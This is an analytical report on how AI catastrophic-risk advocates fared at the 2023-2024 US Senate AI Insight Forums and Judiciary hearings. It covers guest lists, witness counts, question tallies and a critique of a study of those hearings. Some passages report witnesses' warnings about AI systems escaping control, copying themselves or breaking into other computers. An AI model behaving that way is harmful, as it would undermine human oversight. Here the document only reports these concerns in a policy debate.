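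Several guests answered zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the guests with a financial interest in AI, including those who worked for AI companies or invested in them, and that he found this "a bit disappointing". He was also a little surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

His observation is hard to check, because the numbers did not become public and he is hardly neutral. It does fit Ng, who invests in AI companies and whose *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) dismissed "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". But the influence could run the other way, since someone who expects no catastrophe has less reason to stay out of the business. And Kaplan, with as much money at stake as almost anyone there, had written to the senators about catastrophic risk. Money might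 explain some of the zeros, but it can't be the only factor.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, did not give Miller a number for her p(doom) for AGI. She said it was about the same as for other hypothetical and unproven risks, and compared it to the old fear that physicists might create a black hole with a particle accelerator. In her written statement, *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) recalled that people had this fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which then ran without destroying anything. She did not conclude that policymakers could ignore AGI. Since experts disagree and senators can't tell which of them are right, she proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define AGI, devise tests for it and plan what to do if someone built it.

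One weakness of the analogy is that physicists understood accelerators well enough to calculate the danger. Russell made a similar point about the people in the room. He argued that people may be sceptical of the risk if they know how to control such systems, but nobody had raised a hand to say they did.

By Bell's account, the hardest argument was over whether AGI should count as the main doomsday scenario. Most of the guests who discussed it seem to have accepted that AGI was possible, and many thought it would come soon. Bell's side held that dealing with present harms was the best protection against later ones. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* makes this case at more length, citing harms such as biased predictive policing, mass surveillance and the poor pay of workers who sort data and moderate content for AI companies. Bell's group argued that harms like these, left alone, could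 bring down a democracy without any superhuman machine. The group saw no need for Congress to choose between near-term and long-term risks.

The two camps had some common ground. Fidutam criticized effective altruism by name over some of its leading figures' records on race, but said in the same statement that it consulted Tegmark's institute about long-term safeguards. The hosts wrote in their summary that several guests thought work on short-term problems would build the means to handle long-term ones.

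According to Omaar, participants also discussed whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from companies hoping that regulation would keep out their competitors. Guests told Miller that the group quickly rejected the second theory.

### What Bengio, Russell and Bourgon asked for

The guests had submitted written statements of up to five pages, which are a better guide to what the advocates wanted than half a minute of talk about p(doom).

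In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that developers should have to show that an AI is safe before fully training it if it could be catastrophic in the wrong hands or out of control, as drug companies must do for medicines. He did not want governments to test for problems themselves, because requiring companies to prove their AI is safe would push them to spend money on safety.

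Nobody can inspect a system that doesn't exist yet, so Bengio suggested using computing power as a stand-in. Developers would register any model that took more than a set amount of computing power to train, and the regulator would adjust the threshold as methods improved. The regulator would also hold a one-way off-switch. The regulator, not the company's chief executive, would decide whether a powerful model could be released as open source for anyone to download. Bengio also asked for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He wanted several nonprofit laboratories in different democracies to do this work with government money, so that if one lost control of its system, the others could help with the defense.

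Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also wanted developers to prove safety, but before release, whereas Bengio wanted proof before full training. He had set out other proposals at a Senate hearing in July and kept to this one principle for the forum. Because "safe" is too vague to enforce, he would start by forbidding a short list of behaviors: copying itself, breaking into other computers, leaking classified information and defaming real people. A system that did any of these would have to come off the market at once. Open-source models would need code that let a regulator shut down every copy. He conceded that a system could meet these requirements and still do harm.

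Of the three, Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, went furthest. He wrote that if anyone builds AI smarter than people before solving alignment, the most likely result is human extinction. He asked for these things, roughly in order of ambition:

- a registry of advanced AI chips, with their location, owner and use, and more money to enforce export controls on them
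- compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, with the results going to the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department had just announced, which could halt a system that threatened national security
- a new office with the power to license the most advanced AI development
- an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, and which would confine the most powerful chips to a few monitored sites, with no exceptions for armed forces

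He said one of his main points in the discussion was that Congress could not regulate general AI with the approach of the last fifty years.

Kaplan shared much of the worry but asked for much less. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) is mostly about Anthropic's own research and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, Anthropic sets stricter safety standards as its models grow more dangerous, and would pause training if it could not meet them. Kaplan offered this as a "prototype and test case" for later regulation. Bourgon had named the same policy as an example of why voluntary commitments were not enough, because companies could make so much money by continuing. Neither man thought the systems then in use posed an existential threat. They disagreed about who should have the power to stop a company, and the wide count hides this disagreement by including both of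 them.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points that he thought everyone could agree on. Two were that AI has both benefits and risks and that the country needs enforceable guardrails against unscrupulous companies. The fourth was that alignment research is key to lowering existential risk and that the federal government has a role in making it happen quickly. That is close to Bengio's second request, and striking from a Senate majority leader. But Schumer had put alignment on his list of topics in June, so he probably didn't learn of it that morning.

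His second point went against the advocates. He said competition in the open-source community could help make AI safer, provided the leading developers took a more open approach. Bengio had warned in writing that nobody can keep track of the copies of a very advanced model once it is open source, and Russell had warned in writing that people can easily strip out its safeguards. Schumer's list did not include licensing, the off-switch or the burden of proof. The hosts summarized the morning in even blander terms, saying that guests mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration.

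### Complaints about the guest lists and the closed doors

The first forum drew most of the criticism. Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Before the event, she told reporters that the companies would be able to lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them". According to Miller, some journalists called the forum "scripted political theater". Clément Delangue, a guest and the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, said in advance that the guest list might not be the most representative or inclusive. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said there was a lot of skepticism about whether the public's concerns had a place there.

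Schumer answered that the series as a whole would be "above all, balanced", and Heinrich said the hosts were committed to hearing a range of views. Joe Hoellerer, an industry lobbyist, told Seddiq that AI companies disagree among themselves, which is true at least of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The German Marshall Fund saw value in lawmakers sometimes listening, and welcomed the inclusion of researchers and union leaders. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had expected little, said afterwards that she had learned a lot.

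Critics sometimes overstated the imbalance. Eight of the 22 seats at the first forum went to union leaders, civil rights leaders, researchers on AI's harms and Harris, though Lazzaro wrote that the guests were only powerful technology executives. Lazzaro and Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor at the fourth forum, both thought the later forums were better, but Stoyanovich regretted that the unbalanced first forum had been the most visible.

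The improvement did not last through the ninth and final forum, on national security, which Miller judged to be perhaps the least balanced of all. Its 21 guests included the heads of Palantir, the weapons maker Anduril and the drone maker Shield AI, but only two civil liberties groups and one union were represented. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. Most of the industry guests asked for more federal money, and the group hardly discussed the dangers of speeding up military AI. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who attended, disagreed that safety had been neglected. She said nobody wanted to adopt AI carelessly and that responsible use was the starting point for the whole conversation. No AI risk advocate attended, although Bengio, Bourgon and Russell had all been at the doomsday forum that morning.

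After the second forum, the filmmaker Justine Bateman complained that the president of the Writers Guild was the only artist among the 43 guests so far. The seventh forum, five weeks later, included a musician and the unions for screen actors and for stage and film crews. Copyright had been on Schumer's list since June, so their inclusion may not have been a response to her complaint.

Civil rights groups wanted more time as well as more seats. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity in technology, said the fourth forum ended before she could raise her hand again about discrimination in lending. Part of Fidutam's complaint was that wealthy believers in existential risk were drawing support away from groups that fight algorithmic injustice. That may be true of donations, but at least ten of the 165 forum seats went to civil rights and civil liberties organizations, including the NAACP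 and the American Civil Liberties Union, more than twice as many as went to AI risk advocates.

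## Witnesses at AI hearings in 2023 and 2024

Committees held their own hearings on AI before, during and after the Insight Forums. The best-studied are the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held from May 2023 to September 2024 under Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The two senators wanted the hearings to lead to a law, and by the third they had circulated a framework for one.

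The second hearing in the series was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Other parts of the committee had therefore already held three AI hearings.

### Six hearings and 21 witnesses

Twenty-one people testified, and none of them appeared twice.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Narrow count | Added by the wide count |
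|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules for Artificial Intelligence, 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) | None | Altman |
| 2. Principles for Regulation, 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila and the University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | Bengio, Russell | Amodei |
| 3. Legislating on Artificial Intelligence, 12 September 2023 | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | None | None |
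| 4. The Future of Journalism, 10 January 2024 | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) | None | None |
| 5. Election Deepfakes, 16 April 2024 | Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (DeepMedia), David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state) | None | None |
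| 6. Insiders' Perspectives, 17 September 2024 | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face, formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley, formerly Meta) | Saunders | Toner |
| Total | 21 | 3 | 3 |

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the first hearing, Blumenthal says the senators wanted Altman there because he had drawn attention to "the pitfalls as well as the promise" of AI. Altman told them he feared that he and other developers could "cause significant harm to the world". He signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

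Independent advocates contributed to that hearing only in writing. Blumenthal put a three-page memorandum from Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute into the record. He also added letters from engineering societies, a trade group and others, and a report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy that fills more than 1,200 of the record's pages. He ended his opening statement by promising more hearings, listing "other industry leaders" first, then experts and academics.

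The second hearing, ten weeks later, focused on risk from the start. The panel consisted of three witnesses who had all warned of catastrophe. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal mentioned human extinction within a few minutes of opening the hearing. He had read the witnesses' written statements and called them "objective, fact-based views on what the dangers are". He also called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in about twelve years in Congress.

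Amodei used most of his oral statement to warn that AI systems might, within two to three years, supply the knowledge that most people lack to make biological weapons. Alan Turing had warned in 1951 about machines taking control, and Russell compared the response with sending aliens an out-of-office reply. Bengio and Russell made several proposals that they would repeat to the forum hosts in December, including Bengio's call for laboratories to develop defenses against AI that escapes control and Russell's call for recalls of systems that break the rules. Bengio also wanted licenses for developers, and Russell wanted people to have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine.

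People who worried about these risks noticed the change. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a volunteer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to be a handful of quotations about extinction risk, as for the May hearing, but there were so many that it became a partial transcript. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strict AI laws, praised senators and witnesses for a "substantive discussion" of existential risk.

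Advocates held two of the three witness seats, and the third witness shared their main worry, so they were not a token minority. But a chair who has already made up his mind can also fill a panel with people who agree with him, and Blumenthal said in his opening statement that he had come to favor a new regulatory agency.

Seven weeks later, Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, rebutted the advocates, telling the subcommittee that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality", because people will always decide how much power to give to AI models. No advocate was on the panel. Smith, who testified next, was closer to the advocates' position than might be expected of a company witness. He endorsed licenses for advanced models and asked for emergency brakes on any AI that runs an electrical grid or a water supply, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.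 He also said he wanted the threats people worry about to stay in science fiction, implying that they were possible but preventable. The wide count excludes him because he had not made catastrophic risk a public cause.

The next two hearings covered narrower subjects, journalism and deepfakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's website lists three witnesses from the news business and a journalism professor for the journalism hearing. The witnesses at the deepfakes hearing were the heads of three companies that make or detect synthetic media and the secretary of state of New Hampshire, where voters had received robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice that January.

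The sixth hearing was organized around experience inside companies more than catastrophic risk, the theme of the second. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office announced it in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* as a look at guardrails to protect consumers and at what the witnesses had seen firsthand. In the transcript by Hendrix (2024) for Tech Policy Press, Hawley complains that the executives at earlier hearings always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. He thought these witnesses "don't have quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture". Blumenthal's opening statement covered foreign interference in elections, fake sexual images of schoolchildren and voice-cloning scams before it reached AGI.

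Two of the four witnesses, Toner and Saunders, made AGI their main subject. Toner said insiders and the public differed most in how they saw AGI. Companies were seriously trying to build it, she said, and many people inside them thought it could lead to "literal human extinction". Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to control advanced AI and resigned in February 2024. He thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years and warned of cyberattacks and new biological weapons. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Of the other two witnesses, Harris had worked at Meta on elections and responsible AI, and Mitchell researches AI ethics. Saunders said the four might have different concerns but believed they could find common ground, for instance on protecting whistleblowers.

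Saunders is in the narrow count because his public work at that point consisted of warning about advanced AI. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) lists no affiliation except his former job at OpenAI, so he was not speaking for an AI company. Toner is only in the wide count, as explained earlier. Saunders would be too if a few months of whistleblowing were considered too little to count as "main public work."

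By the narrow count, advocates had three of the 21 seats, or 14%, about six times their share at the Insight Forums. By the wide count, they had six, or 29%. But four of the six hearings, with 14 witnesses in all, had no advocates by the narrow count. Company executives had five of the nine seats at the first three hearings, which were the ones about general rules for AI.

No union or civil rights organization had a witness at any of the six hearings, although both kinds of group had seats at the forums. On a generous reading, three witnesses spoke for AI ethics and civil rights, the same number as the AI risk advocates. They were Mitchell, Harris and the privacy scholar Hartzog.

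### Leach's study of the series

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed about 15 hours of recorded testimony from the six hearings. She made a table of the witnesses and the interest each represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes across the hearings, and wrote memos on participants' shared beliefs about AI. Her argument draws on the older ideas that assumptions about progress can hide the politics of a technology and that power includes the ability to shape what people believe is in their interest.

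Leach writes in her abstract that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Her paper gives two different totals for the witnesses. In one place she correctly counts 21, and in another she writes that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants". Three of the hearings had three witnesses and three had four, so no combination of whole hearings adds up to sixteen, and the figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

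A recount from her own appendix gives eight witnesses labeled only as technology industry: Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman and Gupta. Three more have a mixed label, and two are labeled "formerly" technology industry. Harris is labeled "formerly Civil Society", although he had worked at Meta from 2018 to 2023.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
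| Technology industry only | 8 | 38% |
| Adding Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell (mixed) | 11 | 52% |
| Adding Toner and Saunders (former) | 13 | 62% |
| Adding Harris (Meta until 2023) | 14 | 67% |

The industry share therefore runs from a bit over a third to two thirds, depending on how witnesses with past or partial ties to a company are counted. "Ten of sixteen" is 62.5%, which matches only a count that treats Saunders, who had just resigned in protest, as a voice of the industry. That seems wrong if the concern is industry influence, because a former employee who tells senators that his company neglected security is closer to being its opponent.

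Some witnesses are hard to classify. Mitchell worked for the AI company Hugging Face when she testified, although she appeared in a personal capacity. Classifying witnesses by the job they held that day would make her the ninth industry witness and bring the industry share to 43%. Marcus had founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought, but he testified as an emeritus professor known for attacking the industry's claims. Counting him as industry would make the May panel all industry, up from two thirds. Bengio's institute, Mila, is a research center with Canadian federal funding. Counting him as industry would raise the industry share of the July panel from one third to two thirds, so the subcommittee's strongest panel of independent critics would become mostly industry.

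Business had an unusually large place among the witnesses. If news companies and trade associations are included, businesses supplied 11 of the 20 witnesses who weren't government officials, or 55%. The equivalent share in the long-run data of Ban and colleagues was about 28%.

Leach's main finding doesn't depend on the count. She identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward often and that senators took up:

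- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of curing cancer one day and admitted that his systems couldn't do it yet. When senators repeated such claims, the caveats tended to drop out.
- AI is inevitable. Dally said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image.
- AI development serves American values and American power, which Leach calls AI nationalism. Gupta warned the senators against copying China's rules, and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wanted AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

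For AI risk advocates, the belief that AI development is inevitable matters most, because many of them wanted to slow it down. At the July hearing, Blumenthal remarked that some experts had called for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed with them about extinction and had given them most of the panel, but he dismissed the remedy they were best known for.

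Leach goes further and argues that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would slow development or limit the companies' power. This is hard to reconcile with Blumenthal's opening statement the same day, which listed a licensing regime for high-risk AI development, outside audits and a new regulator with real enforcement power. He thought a pause was politically hopeless, which is a narrower belief than thinking regulation can't shape the technology.

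Some of Leach's examples also look different in context. To show how widely people believed in AI's benefits, she quotes Russell's estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. In his testimony, Russell contrasted that estimate with Turing's warning that machines would take control. As an example of nationalism, she quotes Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on "the American way of putting things in place", but Klobuchar was arguing for guardrails and complaining that the United States was starting to defer to the rest of the world on such matters. On the other hand, Leach could have made more of Amodei, whose first recommendation in July was to secure the supply chain for AI chips so that the United States would keep its lead. Senators also heard that the country must stay ahead from people who warned of catastrophe.

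The study illustrates each belief with examples but doesn't report how often it came up or how often someone challenged it. It therefore shows that members of both the industry and the Senate voiced these ideas, but not that the senators got them from the witnesses. Leach also assumes that AI systems only copy and predict, and that the promised capabilities won't arrive. This position was difficult to defend by 2026, and it affects what she classes as a misunderstanding. Her complaint that present harms are neglected is easier to defend, because it depends less on what AI will be able to do.

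### Other committees

The three hearings below are a rough sample of the other AI hearings in these years. They come from three committees, two in the House and one in the Senate. All were general hearings on AI policy, held between September and December 2023, for which a transcript or news report names the witnesses. The Commerce list is from the transcript by Hendrix (2023), the Science names are the four people quoted by the privacy association IAPP, and the Oversight list is from the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024).

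| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, 12 September | Victoria Espinel (BSA, a software trade group), Ramayya Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon University), Sam Gregory (WITNESS, a human rights group), Rob Strayer (Information Technology Industry Council) |
| House Science, joint hearing, 18 October | Michael Kratsios (Scale AI), Elham Tabassi (National Institute of Standards and Technology), Caleb Watney (Institute for Progress), Emily Bender (University of Washington) |
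| House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, 6 December | Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Daniel Ho (Stanford University), Kate Goodloe (BSA), Ross Nodurft (Alliance for Digital Innovation), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard University) |

None of the 13 is an AI risk advocate by either count. Five came from companies or their trade associations, including two from the trade group BSA. Bender, Chowdhury and Gregory were there to address present harms such as bias and deception. Bender is also a prominent critic of the idea that AI is heading toward superhuman intelligence.

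Hammond came closest to the advocates' concerns. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI for requiring safety tests of powerful models that could help people make biological agents or cyberweapons. But he mainly argued that the government should adopt AI faster, and he worried about an "excess focus on hypothetical harms".

The Oversight hearing took place a few hours after Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had sat in the Senate's forum on doomsday scenarios. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican in the chair, called the five witnesses "industry witnesses", though only two of them worked for industry groups. She told them that the genie was out of the bottle and that holding back American AI would not stop China. Both are among Leach's three beliefs. Mace was a House Republican speaking at a hearing outside the series, so these two beliefs were evidently not confined to Blumenthal's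 witnesses. The Democrats gave their one seat to Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, whom the record marks as the minority witness.

The sample is too small to prove much by itself. If advocates had held 14% of the seats everywhere, as they did in the Judiciary series, a list of 13 witnesses would still include none of them about one time in seven. But the subjects of other hearings also suggest that advocates were less common outside that series. On the day Altman testified, a separate Senate hearing dealt with AI in government, according to Gibson Dunn's summary of both. Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024* (2024) describes a Senate Homeland Security hearing on how agencies could buy and use AI, held on the same day as the hearing on journalism. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up AI and data privacy in October 2023, and a Senate Commerce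 subcommittee took up fraud and scams in November 2024, with the Berkeley professor Hany Farid among the witnesses, according to Hendrix.

No committee is dedicated to human extinction, so hearings on AI were mostly about other subjects. That would explain the witness lists that included no risk advocates, even if the committees were not hostile to them. The advocates' access therefore depended on a chair who was willing to make catastrophic risk the subject, and the title of Blumenthal's subcommittee was broad enough to let him do so.

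The nine forums, the six Judiciary hearings and the three hearings in the sample had 199 seats in total. Advocates held seven of them, or 3.5%. Six of the seven were at the July 2023 hearing, the doomsday forum and the insiders' hearing, and the other was Tegmark's at the second forum. Five people held the seven seats, since Bengio and Russell each had two. Their return in December, at the invitation of different senators, is a modest sign that they had made an impression, but it could equally mean that staff looking for a scientist worried about extinction had few to choose from.

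In an ordinary week in September 2023, subcommittees of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees heard a total of seven witnesses on AI on the 12th, and Senator Schumer hosted 22 guests at the first AI Insight Forum on the 13th. None of those 29 seats went to an advocate in the narrow sense.

### Company heads first

Critics immediately complained about the order in which Congress heard witnesses. About 60 lawmakers had dined with Altman the night before he testified, according to Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023). At the hearing, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency that would regulate his industry. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations. In the following days, CNBC (2023) interviewed researchers who had not been there, several of whom thought the senators had been much too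 friendly. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said the praise sometimes sounded like "celebrity worship".

They objected partly to how learning from one company would affect lawmakers' thinking. Mitchell worried that the discussions had already "primed" them. She said Congress had chosen to ground the subject in companies' interests when it could have "asked them last". In the AI Now Institute's *Congress Is Racing to Regulate AI*, the institute's Sarah Myers West linked the mood of the hearing to private events such as the dinner. She also thought executives encouraged the idea that AI was too hard for Congress to understand, which left accountability in the hands of industry. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) reported that some people within the industry feared early rules might lock in OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the leaders.

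These critics, mostly scholars of AI's present harms, wanted community organizations, social scientists, auditors of AI systems, and experts on labor and climate, and did not ask for more AI risk advocates. Some thought the May hearing had focused too much on warnings about the distant future. On WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the journalist Will Oremus described two ways of thinking about the threats from AI and said that the "AI safety" view had prevailed in the room. Because Altman voiced that view, many senators first heard the advocates' main concern from a company head.

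The complaint was fair about the order but slightly exaggerated the May panel, where Marcus sat beside the two executives and argued with them. Critics raised the same objection in August, when the guest list for the first Insight Forum leaked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* that the first forum would set the tone for the rest.

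In the Judiciary series, the advocates testified much sooner than the critics. Bengio and Russell testified ten weeks after Altman. Mitchell, the only one of the six researchers in CNBC's article to testify in the series, did so sixteen months after him. She and Harris spoke at the sixth and last hearing, after all eight witnesses representing technology companies. Blumenthal told them there that he feared "we're already beginning to see the horse out of the barn".

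## Speaking time, questions and who was listening

Committees normally limit each oral statement to about five minutes, whoever is giving it, so the length of an advocate's statement doesn't indicate their standing. In Hendrix's transcript of a House Science Committee hearing on AI, chairman Frank Lucas allotted himself the same five minutes to open the hearing. At the insiders' hearing of September 2024, all four opening statements were roughly 650 to 900 words long.

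Members control the question period. Each senator gets a fixed turn, which was seven minutes at the July 2023 hearing and five in September 2024, and chooses which witnesses to question and on what subjects. The senator's own remarks count against that time. The chair can add rounds, as Blumenthal did at both hearings.

### Three measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure is a witness's share of all the words witnesses speak. With n witnesses, an even share is 1/n, or 25% on a panel of four. Witnesses score higher if they give long answers or volunteer to add something. The share also doesn't show whether the questioning was sympathetic or hostile, since a witness may speak at length in either case.

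Another measure is the share of questions that members put to each witness. It better reflects what members want to hear, but it counts a request for a one-word confirmation the same as an invitation to explain the danger of AI. One senator who asks many rapid questions can distort the count.

Counting the members who question a witness avoids that distortion, because each senator counts once. But the count leaves out members who listen without asking anything or have to leave before their turn, and on a small subcommittee it is very low.

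None of the three measures shows what the questions were about, so someone has to read the questions. All three also omit written questions, which colleagues could submit for two weeks after the July hearing because Blumenthal kept the record open.

### The insiders' hearing, September 2024

William Saunders was the panel's only AI risk advocate by the narrow count; by the wide count, Helen Toner was one too. The other two witnesses, David Evan Harris and Margaret Mitchell, mainly work on present harms. Seven senators asked questions.

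The table is a hand count from Hendrix's transcript. Several questions in one turn count as one, and so does a question a senator repeats. Remarks without a question or request don't count. A question to two named witnesses counts once for each. Questions to "anyone" or "all of you" are in the last column, along with two from Kennedy for which the witnesses decided among themselves who would answer.

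| Senator | Toner | Saunders | Harris | Mitchell | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Hawley (R) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Durbin (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Kennedy (R) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Klobuchar (D) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Padilla (D) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blackburn (R) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Share of the 29 to named witnesses | 31% | 3% | 41% | 24% | |

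Saunders got 3%, compared with an even share of 25%. His only question came from Blumenthal, who asked him and Harris together about whether companies reward safety work. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, began her turn by addressing Saunders, but then moved on to online privacy and put her question to Toner.

The question count can mislead. Harris received 41% of the questions, but seven of his twelve came from Kennedy, who wanted to know in plain words what labels and licenses for AI would do, and who told him, "You don't need to thank me. You can just answer it." Without Kennedy's questions, Harris would have had 5 of 22, or 23%. Toner and Mitchell each had four questioners, Harris had three and Saunders had one.

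Saunders did better by word count, because he could answer the questions Blumenthal put to the whole panel, and he answered four of the eight. Based on the length of the answers, he spoke an estimated sixth of the witnesses' words, compared with roughly a third for Harris and about a quarter each for Toner and Mitchell. These shares could be off by a few percentage points. Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists more than 3,500 witnesses and offers transcripts that identify each speaker, which could be used to get exact figures across many hearings.

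The 29 questions aren't independent, since a senator who starts with one witness tends to stay there, so it is fairer to treat each senator's choice of witnesses as a single decision. Of the other six senators, four put all their named questions to one witness and two split theirs between two witnesses. If they had chosen at random, all six would have passed over Saunders about one time in thirteen (0.75⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 0.08), so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Fame may also have played a part, since Toner had sat on the board that dismissed Altman and four senators wanted to hear from her.

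The senators asked Toner reasonable questions, some of them about safety, but nobody asked her about extinction, which she had raised in her opening statement. Hawley used his whole turn to question her, asking whether Altman had told the subcommittee the truth about OpenAI's safety procedures, whether those procedures were good enough, and whether competition with China was a reason to do nothing. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about the government's new agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Blackburn asked about Meta training its AI on British users' posts.

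No senator followed up on Saunders's warnings about biological weapons or stolen models, although he had said that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. He brought up model theft again himself when asked a general question about whether regulation harms innovation.

On a strict reading, three of the 37 questions were about advanced AI or catastrophic harm. Blackburn asked Toner whether AI that can act by itself is a different kind of threat from AI that can only think, and how that relates to AGI. Blumenthal read out a criticism of OpenAI's priorities by Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling very capable AI before he left for Anthropic, and asked whether the panel agreed. At the very end, Blumenthal asked the panel to predict when AI would match people. Saunders gave at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous"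 within about three years.

Harris replied that the date might not matter much to senators. He had been to conferences held by Stuart Russell's laboratory, among hundreds of people trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and found that they wanted almost the same laws as he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI content. Blumenthal agreed that the date "isn't that important and it shouldn't be that important," because the abuses had already begun. So a witness whose field was elections and harm to children made part of the advocates' case to the senators, and a count of advocates' words would miss it.

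A question count can also miss influence when a senator repeats a witness's argument. Saunders argued that a large AI disaster would damage the industry as Chernobyl damaged nuclear power. A few minutes later, Blumenthal made the same argument using the example of a food company and an outbreak of listeria. Toner had brought up food safety just before Saunders spoke, so Blumenthal may have been combining the two. He had argued for regulation for more than a year, though, and had probably already thought along these lines.

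### The hearing on principles for regulation, July 2023

Advocates Yoshua Bengio and Russell held two of this panel's three seats, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic held the third. Four senators asked questions. Applying the same rules by hand to Hendrix's transcript gives these figures.

| Senator | Amodei | Bengio | Russell | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Hawley (R) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
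| Klobuchar (D) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blackburn (R) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Share of the 21 to named witnesses | 67% | 10% | 24% | |

The advocates had two thirds of the seats but got one third of the questions to named witnesses. The rest went to the company head, Amodei. Of Hawley's ten questions to him, seven were about Google's stake in Anthropic and what Google might do with its technology, and three were about where chips are made and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. Hawley was treating Amodei more as a representative of big technology companies than as an expert on catastrophe, so the number of questions was not a sign of favor.

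The witnesses shared the nine questions to the whole panel much more evenly. Amodei answered seven, and Bengio and Russell six each. By a rough estimate, Amodei spoke about 40% of the witnesses' words, Russell a third and Bengio a quarter. The advocates therefore had close to 60%, not far below their share of seats. Whether the subcommittee seems to have neglected them depends on whether one counts questions or words.

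None of the seven questions addressed to Bengio or Russell by name was about catastrophic risk. Klobuchar asked about labels on fake election videos, people's control over their own image and voice, and researchers' access to social media data. Blackburn asked Russell about privacy, whether the industry could regulate itself, and how songwriters could keep making a living. Russell said he was "not really an expert on copyright at all" and recommended a colleague for a future hearing.

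Four of the 30 questions were clearly about catastrophe, and Blumenthal asked all four. He asked whether people could develop countermeasures against superhuman AI, and whether the law should require a way to shut down systems that spread out of control. He also asked about AutoGPT, a program that turned chatbots into agents acting on the internet, and about how much expertise the people testing models for biological dangers should have.

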